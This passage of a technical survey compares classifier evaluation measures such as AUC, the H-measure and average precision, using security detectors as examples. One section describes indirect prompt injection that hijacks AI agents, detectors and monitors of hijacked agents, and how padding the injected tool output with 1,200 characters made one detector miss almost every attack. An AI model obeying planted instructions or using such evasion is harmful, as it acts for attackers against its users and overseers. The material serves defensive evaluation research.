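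|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | P P P N N | P P N N N | 60% | 21/25 = 0.84 |
| Ranking 2 | N P P P P | N N N N P | 80% | 16/25 = 0.64 |

Ranking 2 makes half as many errors, but its two errors are at the ends of the list, where they put the most pairs in the wrong order.

Ling and colleagues then compared all possible rankings of up to 16 examples with each other. For ten examples, when two rankings differed on both measures, the same one was better on both in 96% of cases. About 15 times as many pairs differed only in AUC as differed only in accuracy, but these finer distinctions help only if they reflect something the user cares about. They concluded that AUC should replace accuracy in comparisons of learning algorithms. Their evidence is too narrow for that conclusion, because it covers only classes of equal size and a threshold in the middle of the list.

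Cortes and Mohri calculated the average AUC over all rankings with a given number of errors. If the numbers of misses and false alarms are both fixed, the average equals the balanced accuracy, which is halfway between the two limits on AUC given above. If only the total number of errors is fixed, the average AUC rises with accuracy, and the two are equal when the classes are the same size.

The AUC of an individual ranking can still be far from the average, especially when the classes are uneven and errors are common. Reordering examples on the same side of the threshold can change the AUC but not the number of errors, so minimising errors alone does not favour the ordering with the highest AUC.

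Cortes and Mohri also tested RankBoost, an algorithm that maximises the number of correctly ordered pairs. On a data set of yeast proteins, it reached an AUC of 78.5% but an accuracy of only 45.3%. A decision-tree method had a lower AUC (73.3%) but a much higher accuracy (71.1%). Labelling every protein as the larger class would have been 68.8% accurate. An extreme threshold on RankBoost's ranking would have produced those same labels, so its low accuracy must be due to the threshold.

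Maximising AUC directly may bring little practical gain. In separate experiments, Cortes and Mohri found that AdaBoost, a related algorithm for classification, made significantly fewer errors than RankBoost and had a similar AUC.

### The objection that AUC is incoherent

Researchers often treat AUC as a summary of how well a classifier would perform across many possible thresholds and costs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that this use is "fundamentally incoherent". His argument has five steps:

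1. Misses and false alarms have different costs, and only their ratio matters for choosing a threshold. A single number can express it: c = c_miss / (c_miss + c_alarm). At c = 0.5 both errors are equally bad, and at c = 0.75 a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.
2. For each value of c there is a threshold with the lowest expected loss, and the operator will use it.
3. If c is unknown, a sensible summary averages this lowest loss over a distribution of likely values of c.
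4. That distribution has to come from the problem. The harm done by missing a fraudulent payment doesn't depend on which program was looking for it.
5. AUC is equivalent to such an average, but its distribution of c depends on the scores of the classifier under evaluation.

The last step needs a proof. Scale the costs so that c_miss + c_alarm = 1. Provost and Fawcett's formula for the expected cost at threshold t then becomes

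loss = c × p × (1 − TPR(t)) + (1 − c) × (1 − p) × FPR(t)

At the best threshold, either label has the same expected cost for an example with exactly that score. If f⁺ and f⁻ are the probability densities of the positive and negative scores, this means that c × p × f⁺(t) = (1 − c) × (1 − p) × f⁻(t). Solving for c gives the value for which t is the best threshold:

c(t) = (1 − p) f⁻(t) / [p f⁺(t) + (1 − p) f⁻(t)]

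This assumes a smooth ROC curve without dents. Now draw the thresholds from the scores of all examples, whose density is p f⁺(t) + (1 − p) f⁻(t). Multiplying the loss by this density cancels the denominator of c(t), which leaves

average lowest loss = p(1 − p) ∫ [(1 − TPR(t)) f⁻(t) + FPR(t) f⁺(t)] dt = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC)

Each of the two terms in the integral gives the probability that a negative outscores a positive, which is 1 − AUC, so a higher AUC means a lower average loss. But both the thresholds and the function that converts them into values of c come from the classifier's own scores.

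Provost and Fawcett's two ranking functions, both with an AUC of 0.70, show how much the implied costs can differ. For the function that recognises 20 of the positives, the AUC implies an 80% chance that c is 5/8, which makes a miss 1.67 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 20% chance that misses cost nothing. For its mirror image, which recognises 20 of the negatives, the AUC implies an 80% chance that c is 3/8, which makes a miss 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 20% chance that false alarms cost nothing. The average loss is 0.15 for both functions, but it rests on different assumptions about the costs in the same problem. Hand likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

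### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of c for every classifier. By default this is the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density 6c(1 − c), which is highest when both errors cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. The measure is

H = 1 − L / L_max

where L is the average lowest loss and L_max is the same average for a classifier whose scores do not separate the classes at all. H is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. Hand advises researchers who know more about the costs to use their own distribution and to report the default value as well.

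With equal classes and the default distribution, Provost and Fawcett's two functions both have an H of 0.26. If misses are probably the more serious error, Hand suggests Beta(4,2), which peaks at c = 0.75. The function that recognises positives then has an H of 0.16, and its mirror image has a higher H of 0.34 because it can catch every positive at an FPR of 60%.

H and AUC can also rank classifiers differently on real data. Hand trained two models on data from a small set of bank customers. The model that used age, children, other dependents and phone ownership had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. The other, which used home value and regular payments, had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. These differences are tiny and Hand gives no margins of error, so the example shows only that the two measures can disagree.

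H has its own drawbacks for classifiers under attack. It uses the convex hull of the ROC curve, and *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) points out that this inflates the measured performance. One of Hand's artificial curves has an AUC of 0.5 and an H of 0.348, while two others have an AUC of 0.75 and an H below 0.3. If an attack pushes the whole curve below the diagonal, the hull becomes the diagonal. H is then 0 whether the AUC is 0.4 or 0, so it can't show how far the attack pushed the curve down.

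H also depends on prevalence, which Hand considers necessary in a measure of loss. H values from different papers may not be comparable, because its default distribution of costs has changed. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposed one that varies with the sizes of the classes.

### The reply and what it settles

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject the assumption that operators always use the best threshold. Some operators do not know about ROC curves, and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on another.

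They choose the costs and the threshold independently. The threshold is the score of a randomly selected example. The costs enter through a number they call the skew, which combines c with the prevalence:

z = c × p / [c × p + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

All values of z from 0 to 1 are equally likely, whichever classifier is under evaluation. The expected loss is then

(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

AUC therefore corresponds to an average loss under the same distribution of costs for every classifier, which removes the incoherence. The average balanced accuracy over these thresholds is 1/4 + AUC/2. Even a perfect ranking averages only 3/4, because many randomly chosen thresholds are bad. For the ten examples in the previous section, the formula gives 0.607, while the average over the eleven thresholds in the table is 0.597. This difference shrinks as the number of examples grows.

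Flach and colleagues also argue that anyone who wants to assume the best thresholds already had a simpler tool, the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable loss against the skew. The H measure differs from this area by using c instead of the skew and a Beta(2,2) distribution instead of a uniform one. Flach and colleagues see no stronger justification for either change, and Hand himself calls the choice of Beta(2,2) arbitrary.

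Hand and Anagnostopoulos replied that this interpretation of AUC is coherent but unsuitable for most purposes. An operator who takes the threshold from a random example is as likely to flag almost everything as almost nothing. They accept that thresholds may differ between classifiers when resources are limited, as when a fraud team can investigate only a certain share of transactions. Even then, AUC treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

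Both proofs are correct. Hand's proof shows that AUC is not an average loss when each classifier uses its best thresholds and all classifiers share the same distribution of costs. The reply shows that, with a shared distribution, AUC is an average loss if the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen example. Neither side disputes that AUC measures ranking. The objection to the random threshold is strong in security, because an email filter that must keep its FPR below 1% will never use most of the thresholds in the average.

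Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, matched measures to the ways operators set thresholds. They compared two models, assuming that all values of c were equally likely. Model A had the higher AUC (0.791 against 0.671), but Model B had the better Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the true label. The table shows the expected loss, so lower is better.

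| How the operator sets the threshold | Matching measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | Accuracy | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, treating scores as probabilities | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of examples labelled positive equals c | AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A has the lowest loss in the table, but only when the operator sets the threshold by the share of positive labels. Model B is better with the other two methods.

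A filter under attack usually keeps the threshold its operator chose before the attack, as in the first row. The damage depends on the TPR and FPR at that threshold, the prevalence, and how harmful each kind of error is. The ROC curve after the attack shows what TPR and FPR the operator could still get by moving the threshold, but the operator would have to notice the attack and have examples of it to do so.

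## Unbalanced data: what stays constant and what does not

Attacks are rare in most security applications. A mail filter may receive one malicious message in a hundred, and a network monitor may record one attack in many thousands of events. But test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless inputs. When a classifier moves from such a test set to real traffic, some measures keep their value and others change greatly.

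### TPR and FPR at any prevalence

With S⁺ and S⁻ again standing for the scores of a random positive and a random negative, the two rates at a threshold t are

TPR(t) = P(S⁺ ≥ t) and FPR(t) = P(S⁻ ≥ t)

Neither formula contains the prevalence p. Suppose a test set has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and somebody adds 9,900 more negatives of the same kind. About the same share of negatives will score above any given threshold, so the ROC curve and AUC stay the same, apart from sampling error.

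The ROC curve stays constant only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution. If the negatives added to a spam filter's test set are mostly newsletters, which resemble spam more than personal letters do, the FPR rises and the curve moves.

Precision does depend on prevalence. A share p × TPR of all inputs are true positives and a share (1 − p) × FPR are false positives, so by Bayes' rule

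precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives a simpler form:

true alarms / false alarms = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first factor depends only on how common attacks are, and the second only on the classifier and its threshold. If attacks become ten times rarer, there are about ten times as many false alarms for each true one. To restore the old ratio, an operator needs a TPR/FPR ten times as high. The TPR can't exceed 1, so most of that increase must come from a lower FPR.

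### A good operating point with 99% false alarms

Cárdenas and Baras discuss an operating point that most people would call good, with an FPR of 0.01 and a TPR of 1. A classifier with this point has an AUC of at least 0.99, by the limits given in the previous section.

Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, so a million events include 100 attacks. The detector catches all 100, but it also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,900 normal events, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 100/10,099, so only about 1% of its alarms are for attacks.

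| Prevalence | Precision at FPR 0.01 and TPR 1 | FPR that would give a precision of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

A detector that is wrong on only 1% of normal events can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. People tend to assume that most of its alarms are right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 1999.

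Cárdenas and Baras add that very low FPRs, such as 0.001 and 0.005, are hard to compare by eye. With a TPR of 1 and one attack in 10,000 events, lowering the FPR from 0.005 to 0.001 raises the precision from 2% to 9%, but the two points nearly coincide on an ordinary ROC graph.

Cárdenas and Baras propose an alternative, the B-ROC curve (B for Bayesian), which plots the TPR on the vertical axis against 1 − precision, the share of alarms that are false, on the horizontal axis. Operators seldom know the prevalence exactly, so the graph has a separate curve for each of several values. In their example, the prevalence ranges from one attack in 10 events to one in 10 million.

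The next table does the same for the earlier model with two bell curves of equal width, which has an AUC of 0.921. Each of the last three columns gives points on one B-ROC curve.

| FPR | TPR | False alarms at 10% prevalence | False alarms at 1% prevalence | False alarms at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 20% of all alarms | 73% | 96% |
| 5% | 64% | 41% | 89% | 99% |
| 16% | 84% | 63% | 95% | 99.5% |

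At a prevalence of 10%, an operator can choose a threshold that catches more attacks or one whose alarms are more often correct. At 0.1%, nearly all alarms are false at each of these thresholds. An attacker can move the operator from one column to another by changing how often they attack, without altering any input.

### What counts as one decision

Cárdenas and Baras ask designers to state the expected likelihood of an attack and the unit of analysis, meaning what the classifier counts as one example. For a network monitor, the unit could be a packet, a connection or a whole session. The choice of unit affects both the FPR and the prevalence.

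Suppose a monitor checks each packet with an FPR of 0.1%. If a session has 100 packets and the errors are independent, the monitor's FPR per session is the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session, which is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Both rates are correct, but an analyst who investigates sessions needs the per-session rate.

A monitor for a surgical robot can make thousands of decisions an hour. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) added false joint positions to recordings from a research robot and used a neural network to score windows of 227 milliseconds. If the windows don't overlap, that makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, and an FPR of 1% would mean about 160 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require an FPR of 0.006%. In the experiment, each window shared 25 of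 its 30 frames with the next, so a monitor that scored all of them would make about six times as many decisions.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest false movement that the network could detect with an AUC of 0.9. It was 0.14 mm for a sudden step and 0.03 mm for random noise, both far below the 1 mm that they take as the clinical limit, but 1.3 mm for a gradual drift. When they then limited the number of false alarms, they found no usable threshold for any of the three attacks, at any limit that their test data allowed them to estimate. A small share of normal windows had very high scores. These windows hardly lower the AUC, but a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes the attacks. The researchers warn that AUC does not show how well a monitor would work in deployment, and the abstract's statement that theirs can detect steps well below 1 mm holds only for AUC.

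### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may act on them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that examine the record of an agent's tool calls after a session and judge whether an attacker hijacked the agent.

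The main data set was AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions involving email, banking, the web, coding and medicine. The test portion contained 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. The harmless sessions included 600 ordinary ones and 225 "hard negatives", which are easy to mistake for hijacked sessions.

The researchers set each trained detector's threshold at the score that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached. They measured the TPR and FPR on the test sessions, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the precision would be if only 2% of sessions were hijacked. The table also includes AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. It has its own decision rule and needs no training on the data.

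| Detector | AUC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tools used | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Neural network on the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Logistic regression on the full text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | at least 0.771 | 15 |
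| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |

The regression on behaviour and tools has an AUC of 0.879 and a precision of 7.6%, which means 12.2 false alarms for every true one. On the test set, where half the sessions are hijacked, the same TPR and FPR give a precision of 80%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the precision would be 0.4%.

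Only the detector that reads the full text keeps a precision above one half, and this is weak evidence of how it would perform on real agents. Its strongest sign of a harmless session was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and under 5% of the hijacked ones. It had learned how the data set's creators generated the sessions. Its AUC was 0.520 on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs with 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked the AgentDojo sessions better than chance.

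AlignmentCheck did much better there. Its AUC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude, so the two versions rank sessions about equally well. At a 2% attack rate, however, precision was 0.096 with Llama and about three times higher with Claude, at 0.320, although the second figure is uncertain (0.203 to 0.591). Precision differed because the two versions had different operating points. Both caught about 90% of the hijacked sessions, but the Llama version flagged 17% of the harmless ones and the Claude version 4%.

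#### Which negatives are in the test set

The hard negatives show why a constant ROC curve depends on the make-up of each class. At the same threshold, the regression on behaviour and tools flags 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. Its precision at a 2% attack rate changes accordingly:

| Harmless sessions in the test | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
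| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

The attack rate is 2% in every row. A security team that knows its attack rate exactly can still misestimate precision by a factor of three if its harmless sessions differ from those in the test.

New tools had a similar effect. When the researchers hid all tool names from the detectors, the neural network's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its FPR rose from 0.045 to 0.737. The regression on behaviour alone, which does not use tool names, kept its AUC of 0.830, so the neural network went from much better than this regression to worse. The positives can change too. Adding 1,200 characters to the tool output that carried the attacker's instructions cut the TPR of the regression on behaviour and tools from 0.771 to 0.033. The researchers did not check whether an agent would still follow the padded instructions.

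#### The audit of eleven evaluations

Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven published evaluations of agent detectors. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples. No evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, and six did not test on data from a second source. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches, not a systematic review, so they may have missed some.

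Precision figures from these evaluations are not comparable. A detector with a TPR of 0.771 and an FPR of 0.192 would have a precision of 44% on the test set with the smallest share of attacks and 96% on the one with the largest. A detector that flagged every session would have a precision of 86% on that second test set.

### Precision-recall curves and average precision

Unlike the ROC curve, precision shows the effect of rare positives, so many researchers instead plot the precision-recall curve, which is precision against TPR (also called recall). At the lowest threshold, the classifier labels everything positive, so the TPR is 1 and the precision equals the prevalence.

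Average precision (AP) summarizes this curve as the mean of the precision values at each positive, going down the ranking. For the ten examples used earlier, ranked P P N N N N N N P N, the precision is 1/1 at the first positive, 2/2 at the second and 3/9 at the third, so the AP is 0.78. If every negative appeared ten times, the last value would be 3/63 and the AP would fall to 0.68, but the AUC would stay at 0.714. A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5 at any prevalence, but its AP is roughly equal to the prevalence, so an AP of 0.2 is poor when 20% of examples are positive and impressive when 0.1% are.

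Joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with a straight line can overstate the area under the curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show that the points between two thresholds lie on a straight line on a ROC graph but not on a precision-recall graph. In their example with 20 positives, one threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives, and a lower one gives 10 true and 30 false. Between them, each additional true positive brings five more false ones. At 7 true positives there are 15 false ones, so precision is 0.32, while a straight line would give 0.40. In an extreme case with a single measured point, the straight line gives an area of 0.50 and the correct method gives 0.031.

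### The case for average precision

Davis and Goadrich argue that ROC curves can look too optimistic when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because a large change in the number of false positives then changes the FPR only slightly. In their example, two cancer detection algorithms have ROC curves that look similar and close to ideal, but their precision-recall curves show plenty of room for improvement and a clear advantage for one of them.

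They also prove that, for a fixed data set, one ROC curve is at or above another everywhere if and only if the same holds for the precision-recall curves. At equal TPR, two classifiers have the same number of true positives, so the one with the lower FPR has fewer false positives and therefore higher precision. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can rank two classifiers differently only when the curves cross.

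The paper gives an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Ranking 2 | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Ranking 1 puts over half of the positives near the top. The figures for ranking 2 match a list in which the 20 positives are spread evenly among the 500 highest-scoring negatives, giving a precision of about 20/520, or 3.8%, at every threshold. Ranking 1 is better for an analyst who has time for 20 cases, but ranking 2 is better for someone who must find all 20 positives, because it does so with 500 false alarms and ranking 1 produces more.

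*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares several kinds of plot on simulated scores, using balanced and unbalanced classes and five levels of performance from random to perfect. It also re-analyses the results of a published bioinformatics study. It concludes that the precision-recall plot is the most informative for unbalanced data.

Imani and colleagues offer more recent evidence, from a set of 284,807 card payments that includes 492 frauds. Their most striking case is a logistic regression with and without ADASYN, a method that adds artificial positives to the training data:

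| | Without ADASYN | With ADASYN |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 148 | 92 | 132 |
| False alarms | 15 | 6,595 |
| Precision | 86% | 2% |
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.708 | 0.711 |

AUC rose slightly while false alarms multiplied by 440, which they present as a failure of AUC. But the area under the precision-recall curve rose slightly too. The ranking hardly changed, but many more payments scored above the threshold, and no measure that averages over all thresholds will show that. Imani and colleagues report a drop in the precision-recall area from 0.821 to 0.704 for logistic regression with SMOTE, a related method, but the 0.821 in their table belongs to a random forest. For logistic regression, the area went from 0.708 to 0.705.

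### The case against a general preference

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that AP is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They start by writing both measures in the same form. Let t be the score of a random positive and S the score of a random input. Then

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AP = 1 − (1 − p) × E[FPR(t) / P(S ≥ t)]

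where E is the average over all positives. The first line holds because FPR(t) is the share of negatives that outscore a given positive. The second holds because AP is the average precision at the positives' scores, and precision is 1 minus the share of alarms that are false. Both measures average the FPR, but AP divides it by the share of all inputs that score at least t. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there count for more.

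Their second theorem concerns a single correction, in which a positive swaps places with the negative directly above it. Every such swap raises the AUC by the same amount, 1/(m × n), where m and n are the numbers of positives and negatives. The gain in AP is larger the higher up the swap takes place. An invented ranking of two positives and eight negatives shows how much larger:

| Ranking | AUC | AP |
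|---|---|---|
| N P N N N N N N P N | 0.500 | 0.361 |
| Corrected at the top: P N N N N N N N P N | 0.563 | 0.611 |
| Corrected near the bottom: N P N N N N N P N N | 0.563 | 0.375 |

The third theorem applies this to data with two groups, such as patients from two populations. It assumes that the scores are well calibrated in the group where positives are rarer. As the prevalence in that group approaches zero, the correction that raises AP most will almost certainly involve two members of the other group. Selecting models by AP may therefore improve them mainly for the group with more positives. In security, the groups could be two customers of one filter, only one of whom is attacked often.

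McDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly chose the change that most improved AUC, both groups benefited about equally. When they chose by AP, the group with more positives benefited more, and in one version the AUC of the other group fell. Each group in that version had 100 members, so the lower-prevalence group had only about one positive. The results of both versions are averages over 20 random samples. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public data sets, split by sex and by race, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The bias towards the group with more positives grew with the difference in prevalence, but this correlation is based on only eight comparisons.

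The same paper traces how the preference for AP spread. A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed AP was better for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich (2006), who recommend looking at the precision-recall curve but never state that the area under it is the better summary. In a revision of the study of card fraud, *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026), Imani and colleagues still credit Davis and Goadrich with proving that the area under the precision-recall curve is strictly more informative when positives are rare, although the 2006 paper contains no such proof.

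Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend the ROC curve on other grounds in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They use simulations and a case from biology to argue that the curve is robust to imbalance and that its critics have misread the difference between the two kinds of graph.

### What the dispute is about

Critics and defenders of AUC agree that the ROC curve does not change with prevalence and that precision does. They disagree about whether AUC's constancy is a defect or a virtue. Critics object that a classifier with an AUC of 0.97 can still produce thousands of false alarms, while defenders argue that a measure of the classifier should not change when somebody collects more negatives.

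The disagreement is partly about the purpose of evaluation. McDermott and colleagues mostly have in mind a researcher who compares models without knowing how anyone will use them. That researcher needs the better model to get the higher value and doesn't care whether the values look high. Saito and Rehmsmeier, and Davis and Goadrich, are more concerned with what a reader can learn from a graph about performance on a particular unbalanced data set.

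The choice between AUC and AP also depends on which mistakes should count most. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when missing a positive is the more serious error, as in cancer screening. They recommend AP when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not an issue, as when a laboratory selects a few molecules for expensive tests. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, describe precision-recall analysis as suited to tasks where true negatives add no value. A team that can investigate only the top few alarms is in much the same position as the laboratory. A filter whose misses could be disastrous is closer to cancer screening, although its false alarms must still be few enough for people to handle.

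The rarity of positives matters more than McDermott and colleagues suggest, because the alarm share P(S ≥ t) in their formula depends on prevalence. Prevalence therefore affects how far down the ranking a positive can be and still add much to AP. With one positive in 10,000, precision can't exceed about 9% once the FPR is above 0.1%, so positives ranked below that point add almost nothing. At a prevalence of 50%, the same positives would count nearly in full. Rare positives therefore make the choice between AP and AUC matter more, though they aren't a reason to prefer AP.

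### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

AP from a test set with 45% attacks is of little use to a team that expects 2%, and two APs from test sets with different attack rates are not comparable. Siblini and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020. At each threshold, calculate the precision with Bayes' rule from the measured TPR and FPR, but insert a reference prevalence π in place of the test set's own:

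precision(t; π) = π × TPR(t) / [π × TPR(t) + (1 − π) × FPR(t)]

The AP for a given π is then the average of these values over the positives, as before. For the ten examples, a π of 30% gives the ordinary AP of 0.78, and a π of 1% gives 0.67.

Abbasi and colleagues used this method for their agent detectors:

| Detector | AUC | AP at 10% | AP at 2% | AP at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tools used | 0.879 | 0.523 | 0.232 | 0.156 |
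| Neural network on the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.699 | 0.382 | 0.265 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.338 | 0.089 | 0.048 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

The regression and AlignmentCheck have similar AUCs, but at a 2% attack rate the regression's AP is more than twice as high, which means it ranks more hijacked sessions at the very top. This advantage disappears at a low threshold. When the researchers set both thresholds to catch 80% of the hijacked training sessions, AlignmentCheck's precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.083, slightly better than the regression's 0.076. They therefore recommend reporting AUC, recalculated AP and precision at a fixed threshold, along with a description of the negatives.

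The recalculation gives a narrower margin of error than discarding positives until the test set has the desired prevalence. An earlier version of the study discarded positives, and the margin of error for one detector's AP was about two and a half times as wide. But the formula corrects only for the ratio of the classes. If the attacks or harmless inputs in use differ from those in the test, the measured TPR and FPR no longer apply, nor does the result calculated from them.

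### Few positives make the AUC uncertain

The true AUC does not depend on prevalence, but the precision with which a test can measure it does, because a data set with rare positives usually contains few of them. The formula by Hanley and McNeil given earlier shows how much this matters. Take an AUC of 0.9 measured on 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. With Q₁ = 0.818, Q₂ = 0.853 and A² = 0.81,

SE² = [0.09 + 19 × 0.0082 + 1,999 × 0.0426] / 40,000 = 0.00214

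The standard error is therefore 0.046, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99. Nearly all of the variance comes from the last term in the brackets. Divided by m × n, that term is close to 0.0426/m, which depends only on the number of positives.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error of an AUC of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.015 |
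| 450 | 2,000 | 0.010 |

The standard error of the AUC falls by two thirds with ten times as many positives but does not visibly change with ten times as many negatives. The rankings from Davis and Goadrich also have 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. If those were samples, each AUC would have a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06, about the size of the gap between the two AUCs, 0.813 and 0.875. One of the data sets that Imani and colleagues used has 20 positives. Holding out 30% of it for testing would put six of them in the test set, and an AUC of 0.9 would then have a standard error of about 0.08.

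The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but attacks often are not. It gives a 95% interval of 0.862 to 0.896 for the regression on behaviour and tools, with 831 hijacked and 825 harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues repeatedly resampled the sessions and found almost the same interval, 0.862 to 0.895. On AgentDojo, where thousands of sessions come from only 117 user tasks, they resampled whole tasks instead. Their interval for AlignmentCheck with Llama was 0.909 to 0.951, about twice as wide as the formula's. A tester may likewise learn little more from a thousand variants of one malicious prompt than from a handful of different prompts.

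## How an attack on the scores changes the curve

When an attacker alters inputs, the scores of those inputs change, and a threshold may no longer give the TPR and FPR that its operator measured. If only the positives' scores fall, the points of the ROC curve move down, because the TPR at each threshold drops and the FPR stays the same. If only the negatives' scores rise, the points move to the right. If all scores fall by the same amount, the points move along the curve towards the lower left corner. The curve then looks the same, because an ordinary ROC graph doesn't show which threshold belongs to which point.

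### Four attacks on one classifier

These effects are easy to calculate in the earlier model with two bell curves, where negatives have a mean score of 0, positives a mean of 2, and both a standard deviation of 1. The operator has set the threshold at 2.33, which gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 37%. The FPR and TPR columns in the table show the rates when the operator keeps this threshold during the attack. For the last column, the operator moves the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%.

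| Attack | AUC | FPR | TPR | TPR with the FPR reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 1% | 37% | 37% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.921 | 0.04% | 9% | 37% |
| All positives fall by 1 | 0.760 | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Caught positives drop to just below the threshold | 0.919 | 1% | 0% | 37% |
| One positive in ten falls by 1 | 0.905 | 1% | 34% | 34% |

#### All scores fall

If every score falls by 1, the positives have a mean of 1, and the TPR at the old threshold is Φ(1 − 2.33), or 9%. Every pair stays in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. The operator can undo the damage completely by lowering the threshold by 1.

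Attackers can rarely alter every input, but changes in ordinary traffic can also shift the scores. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. Its average signal on clean prompts ranged from about 0.68 for summarisation to 0.83 for maths problems. Within each of four collections of prompts, the AUC was between 0.874 and 1.000. A threshold that suits one kind of prompt can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the detector separates the classes well within each.

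#### Only the positives fall

If the positives' scores fall by 1 and the negatives' scores don't change, the TPR is again 9%, but the AUC drops to Φ(1/√2), or 0.760. To catch 37% of the positives again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.33 and accept an FPR of 9%. The simulated spam attack by Naveiro and colleagues was of this type.

This attack lowers the AUC, but the drop understates the effect at a strict threshold. A smaller shift of 0.5 would reduce the AUC from 0.92 to 0.86 and the TPR from 37% to 20%, so the filter would miss almost half of what it caught before.

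#### Caught positives stop just below the threshold

An attacker who sees only the filter's decisions has good reason to stop altering a message once the filter no longer flags it. Suppose each positive that the filter used to catch now scores just below the threshold of 2.33. The TPR falls from 0.372 to 0, but those positives still outscore all the negatives below the threshold. Only pairs of a previously caught positive and a false alarm can change order. They make up 0.372 × 0.01 = 0.0037 of all pairs, so the AUC can fall by at most that much. It actually falls by 0.0026, because some of those pairs were already in the wrong order.

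A slightly lower threshold would catch the same positives again, at an FPR barely above 1%. But the attacker could then repeat the attack against the new threshold.

#### Only some positives fall

If an attacker alters a random share q of the positives, a randomly chosen positive is an altered one with probability q. The AUC is therefore a weighted mean:

AUC = (1 − q) × AUC of unaltered positives + q × AUC of altered positives

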